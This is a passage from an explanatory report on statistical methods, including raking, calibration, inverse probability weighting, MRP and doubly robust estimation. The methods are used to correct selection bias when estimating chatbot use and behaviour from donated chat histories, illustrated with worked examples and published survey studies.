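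*Poststratification* divides the donors into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

*weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the donors*

Each younger donor gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each older donor gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The 480 younger users now count as 300 people and the 60 older users as 150. The estimate is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, which is correct.

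Poststratification by age requires each donor's age and a reliable count of the population in each age group. The groups must also be narrow enough that AI use doesn't vary much within them. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans aged 50 to 64 use it, and 19% of those aged 65 or over. If nine in ten donors aged 50 or over were under 65, a researcher who used a single 50-and-over group would estimate that 35% of that group use ChatGPT, compared with Pew's figure of 28%. But very narrow groups may contain no donors, leaving nobody to weight.

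### Raking to several totals

Donors usually differ from the population in more than age. Suppose 60% of the donors have a degree, compared with 40% of adults. To poststratify on age and education, the researcher needs to know how many adults fall into each combination, such as people under 45 with a degree. Often only the separate totals are available. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, give the example of age counts from one file and occupation counts from another.

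*Raking* needs only the separate totals for age and education. The researcher weights the donors to match the age totals, then adjusts those weights to match the education totals. This disturbs the match on age, so the researcher repeats both steps until the weights settle. The table shows how many people each group of donors represents at each stage.

| | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45 or over, degree | 45 or over, no degree |
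|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| After matching age | 313 | 188 | 250 | 250 |
| After matching education | 222 | 257 | 178 | 343 |
| After repeating until stable | 230 | 270 | 170 | 330 |
| Final weight per donor | 0.46 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 3.30 |
| True number per 1,000 adults | 250 | 250 | 150 | 350 |

Both sets of totals now match, with 500 people in each age group and 400 with a degree. But the four groups don't match the true numbers, which the researcher doesn't know. Raking has kept the donors' relationship between age and education, which in this example is weaker than the population's.

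Raking to separate population totals for age and education is often harmless. Suppose a degree raises chatbot use by 20 points in both age groups, from 50% to 70% among younger adults and from 24% to 44% among older ones. The raw estimate is 57%, weighting by age alone gives 48%, and raking gives the correct figure of 45%. Raking goes wrong only if the effect of a degree differs by age. If 80% of younger graduates and 40% of other younger adults use a chatbot, while 30% of older adults do regardless of education, raking gives 44.2%. That is an error of 0.8 points, compared with 13 points without weighting.

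According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025), one weakness of raking is that it doesn't account for combinations of traits. Another is that it can produce extremely high or low weights. Researchers often trim (cap) the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the original bias.

### Calibration

Deville and Särndal showed that poststratification and raking are both cases of a more general method, *calibration*. The researcher starts with an initial weight *d* for each person and looks for new weights *w* that are as close to the initial ones as possible while reproducing known population totals:

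*minimise Σ G(w, d), subject to Σ w × x = X*

Here *x* holds a person's traits, *X* holds the population totals of those traits, and *G* measures the distance between the new weight *w* and the old weight *d*. If the traits only record membership in one set of groups, such as age bands, the result is poststratification. If there are several sets of groups and *G* is *w* log(*w*/*d*) − *w* + *d*, the result is raking.

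Calibration can also use quantities, such as days of AI use, without sorting donors into groups. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults on how many days they had used an AI service in the past week, and their answers imply an average of roughly 1.5 days across all adults. A researcher could choose weights that bring the donors' average down to that figure.

The choice of distance matters in such cases. A simple option is the squared difference between the new and initial weights, divided by the initial weight. Suppose donors used AI on 4 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2 days, and all start with a weight of 1. The new weight is 1 − 0.625 × (days − 4). Someone who didn't use AI at all gets a weight of 3.5, and someone who used it every day gets −0.875, so the estimate would subtract that person's answers. The distance used in raking always gives positive weights, though some may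 be very large. Deville and Särndal also offer distances that keep every weight between limits the researcher sets.

"Calibration Estimators in Survey Sampling" (Deville and Särndal, 1992) reports that in medium to large samples, the choice of distance measure between the original and calibrated weights has only a modest effect on the precision of an estimate. That result is for probability samples, which are usually close to the population before any adjustment. Volunteer samples can differ from the population much more, so the choice may matter more for them.

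In a probability sample, the initial weights come from known chances of selection, so they already give unbiased estimates if everyone responds, and calibration mainly makes those estimates more precise. Volunteers' chances of selection are unknown, so the researcher has to start everyone at the same weight and rely on calibration to remove all of the bias.

### Estimating each person's chance of donating

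With *inverse probability weighting*, the researcher estimates each donor's chance of donating and weights the donor by one over that chance. If there are 260 million adults, half of them under 45, then 800 of 130 million younger adults donated, or one in 162,500, and 200 of 130 million older adults donated, or one in 650,000. Each older donor therefore counts four times as much as a younger one. Dividing the weights of 162,500 and 650,000 by their average across all donors, 260,000, gives 0.625 and 2.5, the same weights as before.

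With many traits, the researcher can't just count donors in each group. Estimating people's chances of donating also requires information about those who didn't donate, which the donated data don't contain. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure that gets this information from a *reference sample*, a probability sample that measures the same background traits but doesn't need to measure the outcome.

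1. The researcher chooses a formula, usually a logistic regression, that turns a person's traits into a chance of donating, *π*.
2. A computer finds the version of the formula that maximises *Σ log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ d × log(1 − π)*. The first sum covers the donors. The second covers the reference sample, where *d* is the number of adults each respondent represents, so it stands in for the whole population. Giving high chances to people who resemble donors raises the first sum, and giving high chances to everyone lowers the second.
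3. The estimate is the sum of *y/π* over the donors, divided by the sum of 1/*π*, where *y* is the outcome.

Chen and colleagues also describe a shortcut for step 2, in which the researcher chooses the formula so that the weights 1/*π* reproduce the population totals. Calibration uses the same condition, which helps explain why the methods often agree. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) notes that weights from a logistic regression and from raking on the same traits become equivalent as samples grow.

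The main advantage of a reference sample is that it can cover traits no census counts. A researcher could ask a probability panel how many online accounts people have, how much they trust scientists and how comfortable they are with their phones, then ask the donors the same questions. Each of these traits was related to donating in some of the studies described earlier. The extra questions cost money, though, and take up donors' time.

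### What the methods assume

All four methods give everyone with the same measured traits the same weight, so they work only if selection is ignorable given those traits. They also need everyone in the target population to have some chance of donating.

Suppose that the donors are still 80% under 45, but chatbot users are now twice as likely to donate as non-users of the same age, perhaps because they find a study about AI more interesting. By the formula for the relative donation rate, chatbot users will make up 75% of the younger donors instead of 60%, and 46% of the older donors instead of 30%. The raw estimate is 69%. Weighting by age lowers it to 61%, which is still 16 points too high, because the weights change how much each age group counts but not the share of users within it. The remaining error is the average of the errors within the groups, which are 15 points among younger adults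 and 16 among older ones.

Now suppose that chatbot users are half as likely to donate as non-users of the same age, perhaps because they have more to hide. Then 43% of the younger donors and 18% of the older ones are users, and the raw estimate is 38%. Weighting by age lowers it to 30%, which is further from the true share.

| Who donates more often | Donors | Weighted by age | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
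| Younger people | 54% | 45% | 45% |
| Younger people, and users at twice the rate of non-users | 69% | 61% | 45% |
| Younger people, and users at half the rate of non-users | 38% | 30% | 45% |

In the last row, the donors' youth pushes the estimate up while the users' reluctance pushes it down. Weighting by age removes the upward error, which had been offsetting part of the downward one. A researcher who sees only the donors can't tell which row applies.

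A small change after weighting isn't reassuring either. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of AI use in Italy, reports that weighting by gender, age and region moved the share of respondents who used chatbots from 80.4% to 80.1%, and treats this as a robustness check. The small change shows that the imbalance in those three traits hardly affected the result, but the sample could still contain far too many people who like technology.

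The second assumption fails when some kinds of people can't donate, as when a study of all adults collects only ChatGPT histories. It fails less obviously when, say, nobody over 80 donates. Raking to a total for everyone aged 65 or over will still run without a warning, but it gives the over-80s' share of the population to donors aged 65 to 80.

Chen and colleagues also assume that people decide independently of one another whether to donate. This assumption fails if donors recruit their friends or a company encourages its staff to take part. The estimate may still be right on average, but the usual margin of error will be too narrow.

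### What weighting costs in precision

Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few people end up counting for many. The usual measure is the *design effect*, the factor by which unequal weights increase the variance of an estimate. According to PracTools' *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to a statistical software package, the most common formula is the one that the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

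*design effect = n × Σw² ÷ (Σw)²*

In the age example, the squared weights sum to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, and the weights sum to 1,000. The design effect is 1,000 × 1,562.5 ÷ 1,000² = 1.5625. Dividing the 1,000 donors by 1.5625 gives an effective sample size of 640.

That is a moderate loss of precision. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) applies the same formula to a 2024 Pew survey and gets an effective sample size of 3,993 from 5,410 respondents, a design effect of 1.35, even though Pew's panel is a probability sample.

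Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it can overstate the loss of precision when the weighted trait predicts the outcome. In the example, age predicts chatbot use and the weighting removes chance variation in the donors' ages, so the variance is only about 1.36 times that of a simple random sample of 1,000 people.

The design effect doesn't measure bias. If chatbot users are twice as likely to donate, the weights are the same as before, so the effective sample size is still 640. The researcher would report 61%, give or take about 4 points, when the true figure is 45%. Meng's version of the effective sample size, which accounts for the bias, would be about 10.

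Weighting on every available trait is therefore wasteful. A trait causes bias only if it is related to both donating and the outcome. If left-handed people donated more often but used chatbots as much as anyone else, weighting by handedness would make the estimate less precise without reducing bias. But researchers normally use the same weights for every question in a study and choose them without looking at the answers, as *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) explains. They may therefore need to include a trait that is useless for one question because it is essential for another. Models of the outcome, covered in the next section, can use different traits for each question.

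### How well weighting works in surveys

Pew Research Center has twice tested weighting on opt-in surveys by asking questions with known answers. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* covers more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels in the summer of 2016. It compares the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, on topics such as voting, volunteering and owning a tablet. It tests raking, inverse probability weighting, matching and combinations of the three. Matching means choosing, for each person in a reference sample, the most similar volunteer.

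They used each method with two sets of traits. One had basic demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region). The other added voter registration, party, ideology and whether someone was an evangelical Christian.

| | Average error across 24 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political traits | 6.3 points |
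| Best result from any method | 6.0 points |

Even the best method left about 70% of the error. Adding the political traits reduced the error by about 1.4 points on average, while replacing raking with a more complex method never reduced it by more than 0.3 points. Sample size also made little difference. Raking on all the traits left an average error of 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 interviews.

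Matching was worse than raking until the starting sample reached about 3,500 people, because a small sample contains few good matches. Most donation studies have a few hundred donors, so raking is probably the better choice for them.

Adding political traits to the weights helped most with political questions. Before weighting, the samples overestimated voting in the 2014 midterm election by 32 points, and the average error on political engagement was 22.3 points. Demographic weights reduced that average by only 2.9 points, whereas adding the political traits brought it down to 10.6. Registered voters were overrepresented by 19 points, and weighting them down also reduced the weight of many people who said they had voted.

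Weighting made the errors larger on questions about personal finances. The volunteers were more educated than the public but poorer, with too few people in households earning $100,000 or more and too many receiving food stamps. Giving more weight to people with less education corrected the education imbalance but made the sample even poorer. As in the last row of the age example, weighting removed one error that had been partly cancelling another.

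For Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau gave the same questionnaire to about 5,000 people from each of three opt-in sources and three probability panels in the summer of 2021. They weighted all six samples in the same way and checked them against 28 benchmarks. The average error was 5.8 points in the opt-in samples and 2.6 points in the probability panels.

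The opt-in samples were much less accurate for some groups. Their average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 points for both groups in the probability panels. This is a problem for research on chatbots because young adults are the heaviest users.

Much of the error in the opt-in samples apparently came from people who answered carelessly. In those samples, 8% of respondents and 15% of those under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. If 8% of a sample says yes to everything, a behaviour with a true share of 1% will appear to have a share of about 9%. Weighting can't remove this error because it assumes that people answer accurately, as *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out.

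Donated records should avoid some of the trouble that careless answers cause in surveys, since someone who says yes to every question still can't easily produce a chat history about everything. But donors usually report their age, education and frequency of use in a survey, and careless answers there would put people in the wrong groups and give them the wrong weights.

Probability panels weren't always more accurate than opt-in samples. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, although Pew's weighting included volunteering and voter registration. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point. People who join a panel and keep answering its surveys are probably more public-spirited than others, and they may also be more willing to donate data.

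Neither Pew study included a benchmark for AI use, and both collected their data before ChatGPT existed, so the errors in a donation study today could be larger or smaller. But Bick and colleagues found that age, sex, race and education explain little about which workers use AI for a task, so demographic weights alone probably won't correct much of the bias.

The 2024 election survey that Chooi examined shows how a bias can survive careful matching. Its organisers drew a target sample of adults from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. For each one, they picked the most similar member of the polling company YouGov's panel, comparing traits such as gender and race. The matched sample still contained too few Trump voters. Among confirmed voters, the data defect correlation for voting for Trump was two thirds as large as the one Meng had calculated for 2016. Some Trump supporters may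 have hidden their choice, but the survey underestimated his share even when Chooi counted as Trump voters all 2,999 respondents who said they weren't sure.

After the election, the organisers weighted respondents on further traits, including how they had voted. This lowered the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 9, but it doesn't show that weighting can predict an election, because the weights used the result. The correction that Chooi borrowed from the 2016 survey did better without using the 2024 result.

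### Weighting on how often people use AI

Pew's results suggest that researchers should weight on traits closely related to the behaviour they are studying, such as voter registration for political questions. For questions about chatbots, the best available trait is probably how often people use AI, because it likely affects both whether they donate data and what their records contain. Probability surveys also measure it.

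A researcher can't use this method to estimate how many people use AI, since the weights would reproduce the survey's figure. It is useful for estimating things that surveys measure badly, such as what people discuss with a chatbot.

In the same population, 45% of adults use a chatbot. Suppose a third of these users use it daily and the others less often. If 40% of daily users and 10% of the others discuss their mental health with it, then 20% of users do so, or 9% of all adults. Suppose also that a researcher collects donated chat histories, and daily users are three times as likely to donate as the others. Daily users then make up 60% of donors but only 33% of users, so 28% of donors discuss their mental health with a chatbot, compared with 20% of users.

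Poststratification on frequency of use gives each daily user a weight of 0.56 and each other respondent a weight of 1.67. This lowers the estimate to the correct value, 20%. Weighting by age would give the correct estimate only if age fully determined how often people use a chatbot.

The method depends on a good benchmark for how often people use AI, and the available ones disagree. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, which is half of all chatbot users. In the Ipsos survey a few weeks later, only 16% of those who had used an AI service in the past week had done so on six or seven days. That is about 8% of adults. Ipsos also counted AI features inside other products, such as the summaries in Google Search, which should have raised its figure.

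This may be partly because Ipsos asked people how many days they used chatbots in one particular week, whereas Pew asked how often they use them in general. People who think of themselves as daily users may skip several days in a typical week. Suppose the researcher sorts donors into daily users and others using their logs, and finds that 40% of the daily users and 10% of the others discuss their mental health. The estimate would be 25% if weighted to Pew's figures and 15% if weighted to Ipsos's. The researcher should therefore ask donors the same question as the benchmark survey, even though the logs are probably more accurate.

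Frequency weights can't correct for differences between people who use AI equally often. Suppose that, among both daily users and the others, people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot are twice as likely to donate as people who don't. The raw share of donors who discuss their mental health rises to 44%. Weighting on frequency lowers it to 31%, only about halfway to the true 20%.

People who use AI equally often can use it very differently. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, yet 5% of them accounted for 64% of the submissions that involved AI.

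Some evidence also suggests that such differences affect who donates. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and at the end asked them to export and donate their conversations. People who used the service more intensively were less likely to donate, the opposite of what the example above assumes. Those who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot were more likely to donate, as were single people and those who had been using the service for longer. Weighting on frequency would therefore still leave people who confide in chatbots overrepresented, and they are probably also the most likely to discuss their mental health with one.

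## What does modelling the outcome add to weighting?

Weighting changes how much each donor counts. A researcher can also model the behaviour itself by using the donors' data to learn how it varies with age, education or frequency of use, predicting it for every type of person in the target population, and averaging the predictions. Like weighting, modelling requires ignorable selection, so it can't correct the bias if people who confide in chatbots are more likely to donate than others with the same traits. But it works better with small groups of donors, and the researcher can choose different traits for each question.

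### From donors to a population estimate

The best-known method of this kind is *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP). Suppose a researcher has 300 donated chat histories and wants to know what share of weekly chatbot users discuss their mental health. MRP estimates this share in four steps.

1. Divide the population into cells, one for each combination of traits. Four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and four regions make 96 cells. That leaves about three donors per cell on average, and some cells will have none.
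2. Fit a multilevel regression to the donors. The model has a baseline and an adjustment for each trait, such as being under 30 or living in the South. It also estimates how much the adjustments for, say, the four regions tend to vary, and keeps an adjustment close to zero if few donors support it.
3. Predict the behaviour in every cell, including the empty ones. The model usually adds up the adjustments as log-odds, so that every prediction falls between 0% and 100%. Suppose the baseline is −0.85, which corresponds to 30%, and the adjustments are +0.5 for people under 30, −0.2 for men, +0.1 for a degree and 0 for the region. The sum for young male graduates is −0.45, or 39%, even if no young male graduate donated.
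4. Average the predictions, counting each cell by the number of people in it:

*estimate = Σ N × p ÷ Σ N*

Here *N* is the number of people in a cell and *p* is the predicted share. Ordinary poststratification uses the same formula but replaces *p* with the donors' raw average in the cell, which doesn't exist if the cell has no donors.

MRP also uses the true number of people in each combination of traits, which raking does not. In the earlier example where a degree affected chatbot use only among younger people, raking was off by 0.8 points. MRP could remove that error if the model let the effect of a degree differ by age.

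### Partial pooling

Suppose that four donors fall into one cell, and three of them discuss their mental health with a chatbot. The raw average is 75%, but across all donors the rate is 30%. With a true rate of 30%, about 8% of such cells would still show at least three out of four by chance. *Partial pooling* therefore averages the cell's own rate with the overall rate, and the cell's own rate counts for

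*(n ÷ within-cell variance) ÷ (n ÷ within-cell variance + 1 ÷ between-cell variance)*

*n* is the number of donors in the cell. The within-cell variance measures how much individuals in a cell differ, and is 0.21 here (0.3 × 0.7). The between-cell variance measures how much the true rates of cells differ. If it is 0.01, most cells have true rates within about 10 percentage points of the overall rate.

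For four donors, the first quantity is 4 ÷ 0.21, or about 19, and the last is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. The cell's own rate therefore gets a weight of 19 ÷ 119, or 16%. The estimate is 0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 30%, or about 37%.

| Donors in the cell | How much the cell's own rate counts | Estimate if 75% of them have the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 37% |
| 40 | 66% | 60% |
| 400 | 95% | 73% |

Actual MRP models pool in a more refined way, pulling a small group's estimate towards what its other traits predict. The estimate for a cell of young people therefore moves more towards those for other young people than towards those for pensioners. The drawback is that the estimate for a small group that really is unusual also gets pulled towards the others.

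### The Xbox election poll

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports a striking success for MRP with volunteers. It analysed a survey that anyone with an Xbox could answer during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The survey collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

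The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell. One regression predicted whether a person supported either major candidate. A second, for people who did, predicted whether that candidate was Barack Obama. Both models included Obama's 2008 vote share in the respondent's state, so the estimate for a state with few respondents relied more on that result.

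The estimate for the day before the election differed from Obama's actual share of the two-party vote by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. The estimates for small groups were also good. For example, estimated support for Obama among women aged 65 or over was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the national exit poll.

Wang and colleagues used only information that existed before the election, but they did the analysis afterwards, so it wasn't a published forecast. The study also covered only one election, and its sample was about a thousand times larger than those of most donation studies.

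Most of the improvement may have come from the traits used for adjustment rather than from modelling the outcome. Gelman, Goel and colleagues also raked the Xbox answers to age, sex, race, education, party and 2008 vote in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*. Raking turned the implausible raw figures into reasonable ones, although it seemed to overestimate Obama's support throughout. The regression results were also stable once the model included sex, age, state, race and party.

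Party and past vote helped because they nearly determine how someone will vote. Suppose Obama now has the support of 90% of people who voted for him in 2008 and 8% of those who voted for his opponent, and that the two groups are equally large. His true support is 49%. If his supporters were twice as likely to answer as other people in the same group, the survey would show 95% and 15% support in the two groups. Adjusting for past vote would give an estimate of about 55%, 6 points too high. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be 66%, 17 points too high. When nearly everyone in a cell gives the same answer, even strong selection within the cell can't change the average much.

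### What could play that part for AI use?

How often people use a chatbot is a much weaker predictor, although it is an obvious one to try. In the earlier example, people who discussed their mental health with a chatbot were twice as likely to donate their data. Adjusting for frequency of use put their share at 31%, when the true share was 20%.

A stronger predictor would be the donor's answer to a direct question that a probability survey could also ask, such as whether they have discussed their mental health with a chatbot in the past year. As with weighting on frequency of use, though, the estimate would mostly repeat the survey's figure. This approach therefore suits outcomes that a survey can't measure well, such as how many messages these conversations contain or how the chatbot replies.

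A trait used for adjustment also needs to be stable. Gelman and colleagues defend adjusting for party partly because it changes more slowly than voting intentions, and because the survey asked about it only once, when people joined. If the survey had asked again later, some new Obama supporters might also have started calling themselves Democrats. Chatbot habits change quickly, so a survey used to adjust donated records should come from about the same period as the records. The Xbox study could use a four-year-old exit poll, but a survey of chatbot use from 2022 would be nearly useless now.

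Adjusting for stable traits can also prevent false trends. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party as well as demographics and found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Similarly, if a news story about leaked chat logs made cautious users stop donating data, their absence could look like a change in how people use chatbots.

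### Counting the people in each cell

The census counts the people in each combination of age, sex and education, but it doesn't record how often they use AI.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with party, which the usual government survey didn't record. They took the counts from the 2008 exit poll, which had 101,638 respondents. There were more cells than respondents, so at least four in ten cells were empty. This probably did little harm, because those cells represent rare kinds of voters.

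Pew's February 2026 survey had about 5,100 respondents. Four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and three levels of chatbot use make 72 cells, with about 70 respondents each on average, but far fewer in cells such as daily users over 65. A researcher could instead combine the census with a model of the survey:

*N(age, sex, education, use) = N(age, sex, education) × share with that level of use in the group*

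The first term comes from the census. For the second, the researcher fits a regression to the survey, which uses data from similar groups to help estimate small ones. Zou used a similar method to build a target population of AI users. Kawano and colleagues warn that estimated counts generally make the results more variable, and that the survey must be large enough to include people in most cells. A model fitted to a few thousand people can give a plausible number for every cell, but the numbers for the rarest cells may be wrong.

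### Combining a model of donors with a model of behaviour

A researcher with access to a survey's individual answers doesn't need to group people into cells. In *mass imputation*, they fit a model to the donors, use it to predict the outcome for each survey respondent, and average the predictions using the survey's own weights. The survey needs to record the same traits as the donor study, but it doesn't need to record the outcome.

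Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, combine this with a model of who takes part:

*estimate = average prediction in the reference sample + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among the donors*

The weights in the second part are one over each donor's estimated chance of donating. If the predictions are too low for some groups, their donors will have higher values than predicted, and the second part adds the difference back.

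The estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning it is close to the true value in large samples if either of the two models is correct. In the earlier example, 60% of adults under 45 and 30% of older adults use a chatbot, and 80% of donors are under 45. The true share of adults who use a chatbot is 45%, and the raw share among donors is 54%.

| Participation model | Outcome model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
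| Correct for both age groups | Correct for both age groups | 45% |
| Correct for both age groups | Ignores age | 45% |
| Ignores age | Correct for both age groups | 45% |
| Ignores age | Ignores age | 54% |
| Halfway between ignoring age and correct | Halfway between ignoring age and correct | 47.25% |

In the second row, the outcome model predicts 54% for everyone. Younger donors are 6 points above this and older donors 24 points below. The correct weights count the two groups equally, so the correction is the average of +6 and −24, or −9 points, and the estimate is 54 − 9 = 45%.

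The last row is the more realistic case, in which both models are partly wrong. Either model alone would halve the raw error of 9 points. Together they leave a quarter of it, because the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors:

*error ≈ average over the population of (π ÷ π̂ − 1) × (m − m̂)*

Here *π* is a person's true chance of donating and *m* is the true average outcome for people with the same traits. Hats mark the models' estimates. If either bracket is zero for everyone, the error is zero.

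But "either model may be wrong" covers only mistakes in how a model uses the measured traits, such as ignoring age or assuming a straight line where there is a curve. Both models still need selection to be ignorable. In the earlier case where chatbot users were twice as likely to donate as non-users of the same age, an outcome model fitted to the donors would reproduce their inflated rates of chatbot use. The correction would be zero, and the estimate would be 61%, the same as with weighting by age. Knowing the correct chance of donating at each age wouldn't help, because that chance also depends on chatbot use.

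*Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) tests the idea in simulations with 500 volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000. When the outcome model was right but the formula for participation was wrong, the raw estimate was much too high and the estimate from weighting alone was too low. A doubly robust estimator came close to the truth. However, it also used a neural network to learn people's chances of participating, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outcome model.

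Uruguay's statistics office used a doubly robust approach on a whole census. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026) report in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* that the 2023 census missed about 10% of the population. In Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. The office first tried copying the answers of similar households to fill in those it had failed to contact. This barely changed the results, because the copies resembled the people it had already counted.

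It then estimated response rates for about 4,500 small areas and calibrated the weights to totals for age, sex and region. This calibration served as the outcome model. The estimated response rates agreed closely with a separate follow-up survey. Donation studies rarely have this much information about the people missing from their samples.

### How much bias can these methods handle?

Kawano and colleagues compared MRP, weighting and several other methods in a simulation where they knew the true values. They treated 1,475,631 Californian records from the American Community Survey as the whole population, and estimated the share of people with means-tested public health coverage in each of 281 areas.

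They repeatedly drew two samples from these records, a probability sample of about 7,300 people (26 per area) and a sample of about 74,000 simulated volunteers. The chance of volunteering depended on survey weight and income relative to the poverty line, but the estimators could use only age, race and sex. Selection was therefore partly non-ignorable, as it probably is in most donation studies.

The study tested three strengths of selection, based on the errors Pew had found in real opt-in samples. Estimates from the raw volunteer data differed from the true share by 3.0 percentage points in the favourable setting, 6.1 in the typical one and 19.0 in the extreme one. The effective sample sizes, after accounting for bias, were about 255, 64 and 7.

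The table shows the typical error for an area, which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Whose outcomes it uses | Favourable | Typical | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample, no model | Probability sample | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Probability sample, with a model | Probability sample | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Weighted volunteers, no model | Volunteers | 4.1 | 6.1 | 18.3 |
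| MRP | Volunteers | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, weighted, with a model | Both | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| The same, with the outcome in the participation model | Both | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Volunteers as prior information | Both | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Average of the two samples' estimates | Both | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.8 |

The first two rows use the same probability sample and no volunteers. Modelling the outcome reduced the typical error from 13.5 points to 5.7 by pooling information across areas.

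Volunteered data analysed with MRP did better than that in the favourable setting, about equally well in the typical one and three times worse in the extreme one. So with MRP, volunteered data stopped helping at a raw bias of about 6 points, close to the 5.8 points Pew found for the average opt-in sample.

The reported uncertainty became misleading even sooner. MRP's 95% ranges included the true value 77% of the time in the favourable setting, 32% in the typical one and almost never in the extreme one. The model's ranges for the probability sample included the true value 95% of the time.

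Adding the outcome to the participation model worked best because it let the chance of volunteering depend directly on the outcome. But this requires a probability sample that also measures the outcome. The method in the next-to-last row has the same requirement. It fits a model to the probability sample and gives the volunteers less influence the more the two samples disagree. In the extreme setting, the volunteers had little influence and the result matched the probability sample.

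Kawano and colleagues recommend this method when the probability sample lacks the outcome and the quality of the volunteers is in doubt. That seems to be a slip, since the method fits a model of the outcome in both samples. Someone studying what people type to a chatbot, which no probability survey records, would have to use MRP or weight the volunteers.

Even a favourable result for volunteers depended on the probability sample having few people in each area. For California as a whole, a random sample of 7,300 people would have a standard error of around 0.6 points, far less than the volunteers' bias in any of the three settings. Volunteers are therefore most useful for studying small groups, or outcomes that a probability sample can't measure.

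The simulation is a limited guide to donation studies. Kawano and colleagues describe mass imputation and doubly robust estimators but didn't test them. Those methods would probably also have failed in the extreme setting if they had used only age, race and sex. The volunteer sample was also hundreds of times larger than a typical set of donors, so a real study would have more random error on top of the bias.

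### What a model does to each donor

Weights are easy to inspect. A researcher can see that one 70-year-old counts for 30 people and worry about it. An MRP estimate comes out of a regression, and it isn't obvious whose answers it depends on. Statisticians have therefore worked out *equivalent weights*, which measure how much the estimate would move if one person's answer changed:

*weight = number of respondents × change in the estimate ÷ small change in that person's answer*

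In the partial pooling example, suppose the cell of four donors represents 5% of the population in a study of 300. Poststratification would give each of the four a weight of 3.75. With partial pooling, the cell's own rate counts for only 16% of its estimate, so each of them gets a weight of about 0.6. The other 84% of the cell's weight is spread over all 300 donors. Pooling avoids the extreme weights that raking can produce.

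The equivalent weights for a linear regression are exact and don't depend on anyone's answers. Researchers normally use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, where the weights describe only how the estimate responds to small changes in the answers people gave, and differ between questions. Lee (2026), in *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference*, derives a formula for these weights and tests the results in simulated samples of 3,000. The logistic estimates were competitive with those from linear models and ordinary survey weights, but not always better.

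*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* extends the idea to MRP and re-examines three earlier analyses.

| | Women who kept their surname | Support for same-sex marriage, California | Support for Biden, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,364 | 6,341 | 4,803 |
| Raw estimate | 46% | 33% | 54% |
| Raking | 26% | 35% | 52% |
| MRP | 29% | 46% | 52% |

The surname survey recruited women through Twitter. Raking gave some respondents weights above 30, and its standard error was about 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for MRP. But MRP's weights didn't match the population's share of highly educated women who had married since 2009, while raking's weights did, even though raking didn't target that share. Adding that combination to the model improved the match and hardly changed the estimate. The mismatch was worth checking, but it didn't prove that the model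 was wrong.

The same-sex marriage data came from national polls in 2004 and were used to estimate opinion in California. Raking ignored where people lived, but the MRP model included their state and so gave Californians much more weight, which probably explains much of the 11-point gap between the estimates. The model also gave negative weights to many other states, especially in the Midwest, so more support there would have lowered the estimate for California. This may be because the model included how each state voted in 2004. If support rose in conservative states, the model would estimate a smaller difference between conservative and liberal states and predict less support in liberal ones.

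In this case, MRP's standard error was nearly three times that of raking. Larger changes to the answers also moved the estimate quite differently from what the equivalent weights predicted, so these weights can mislead when the model is complicated.

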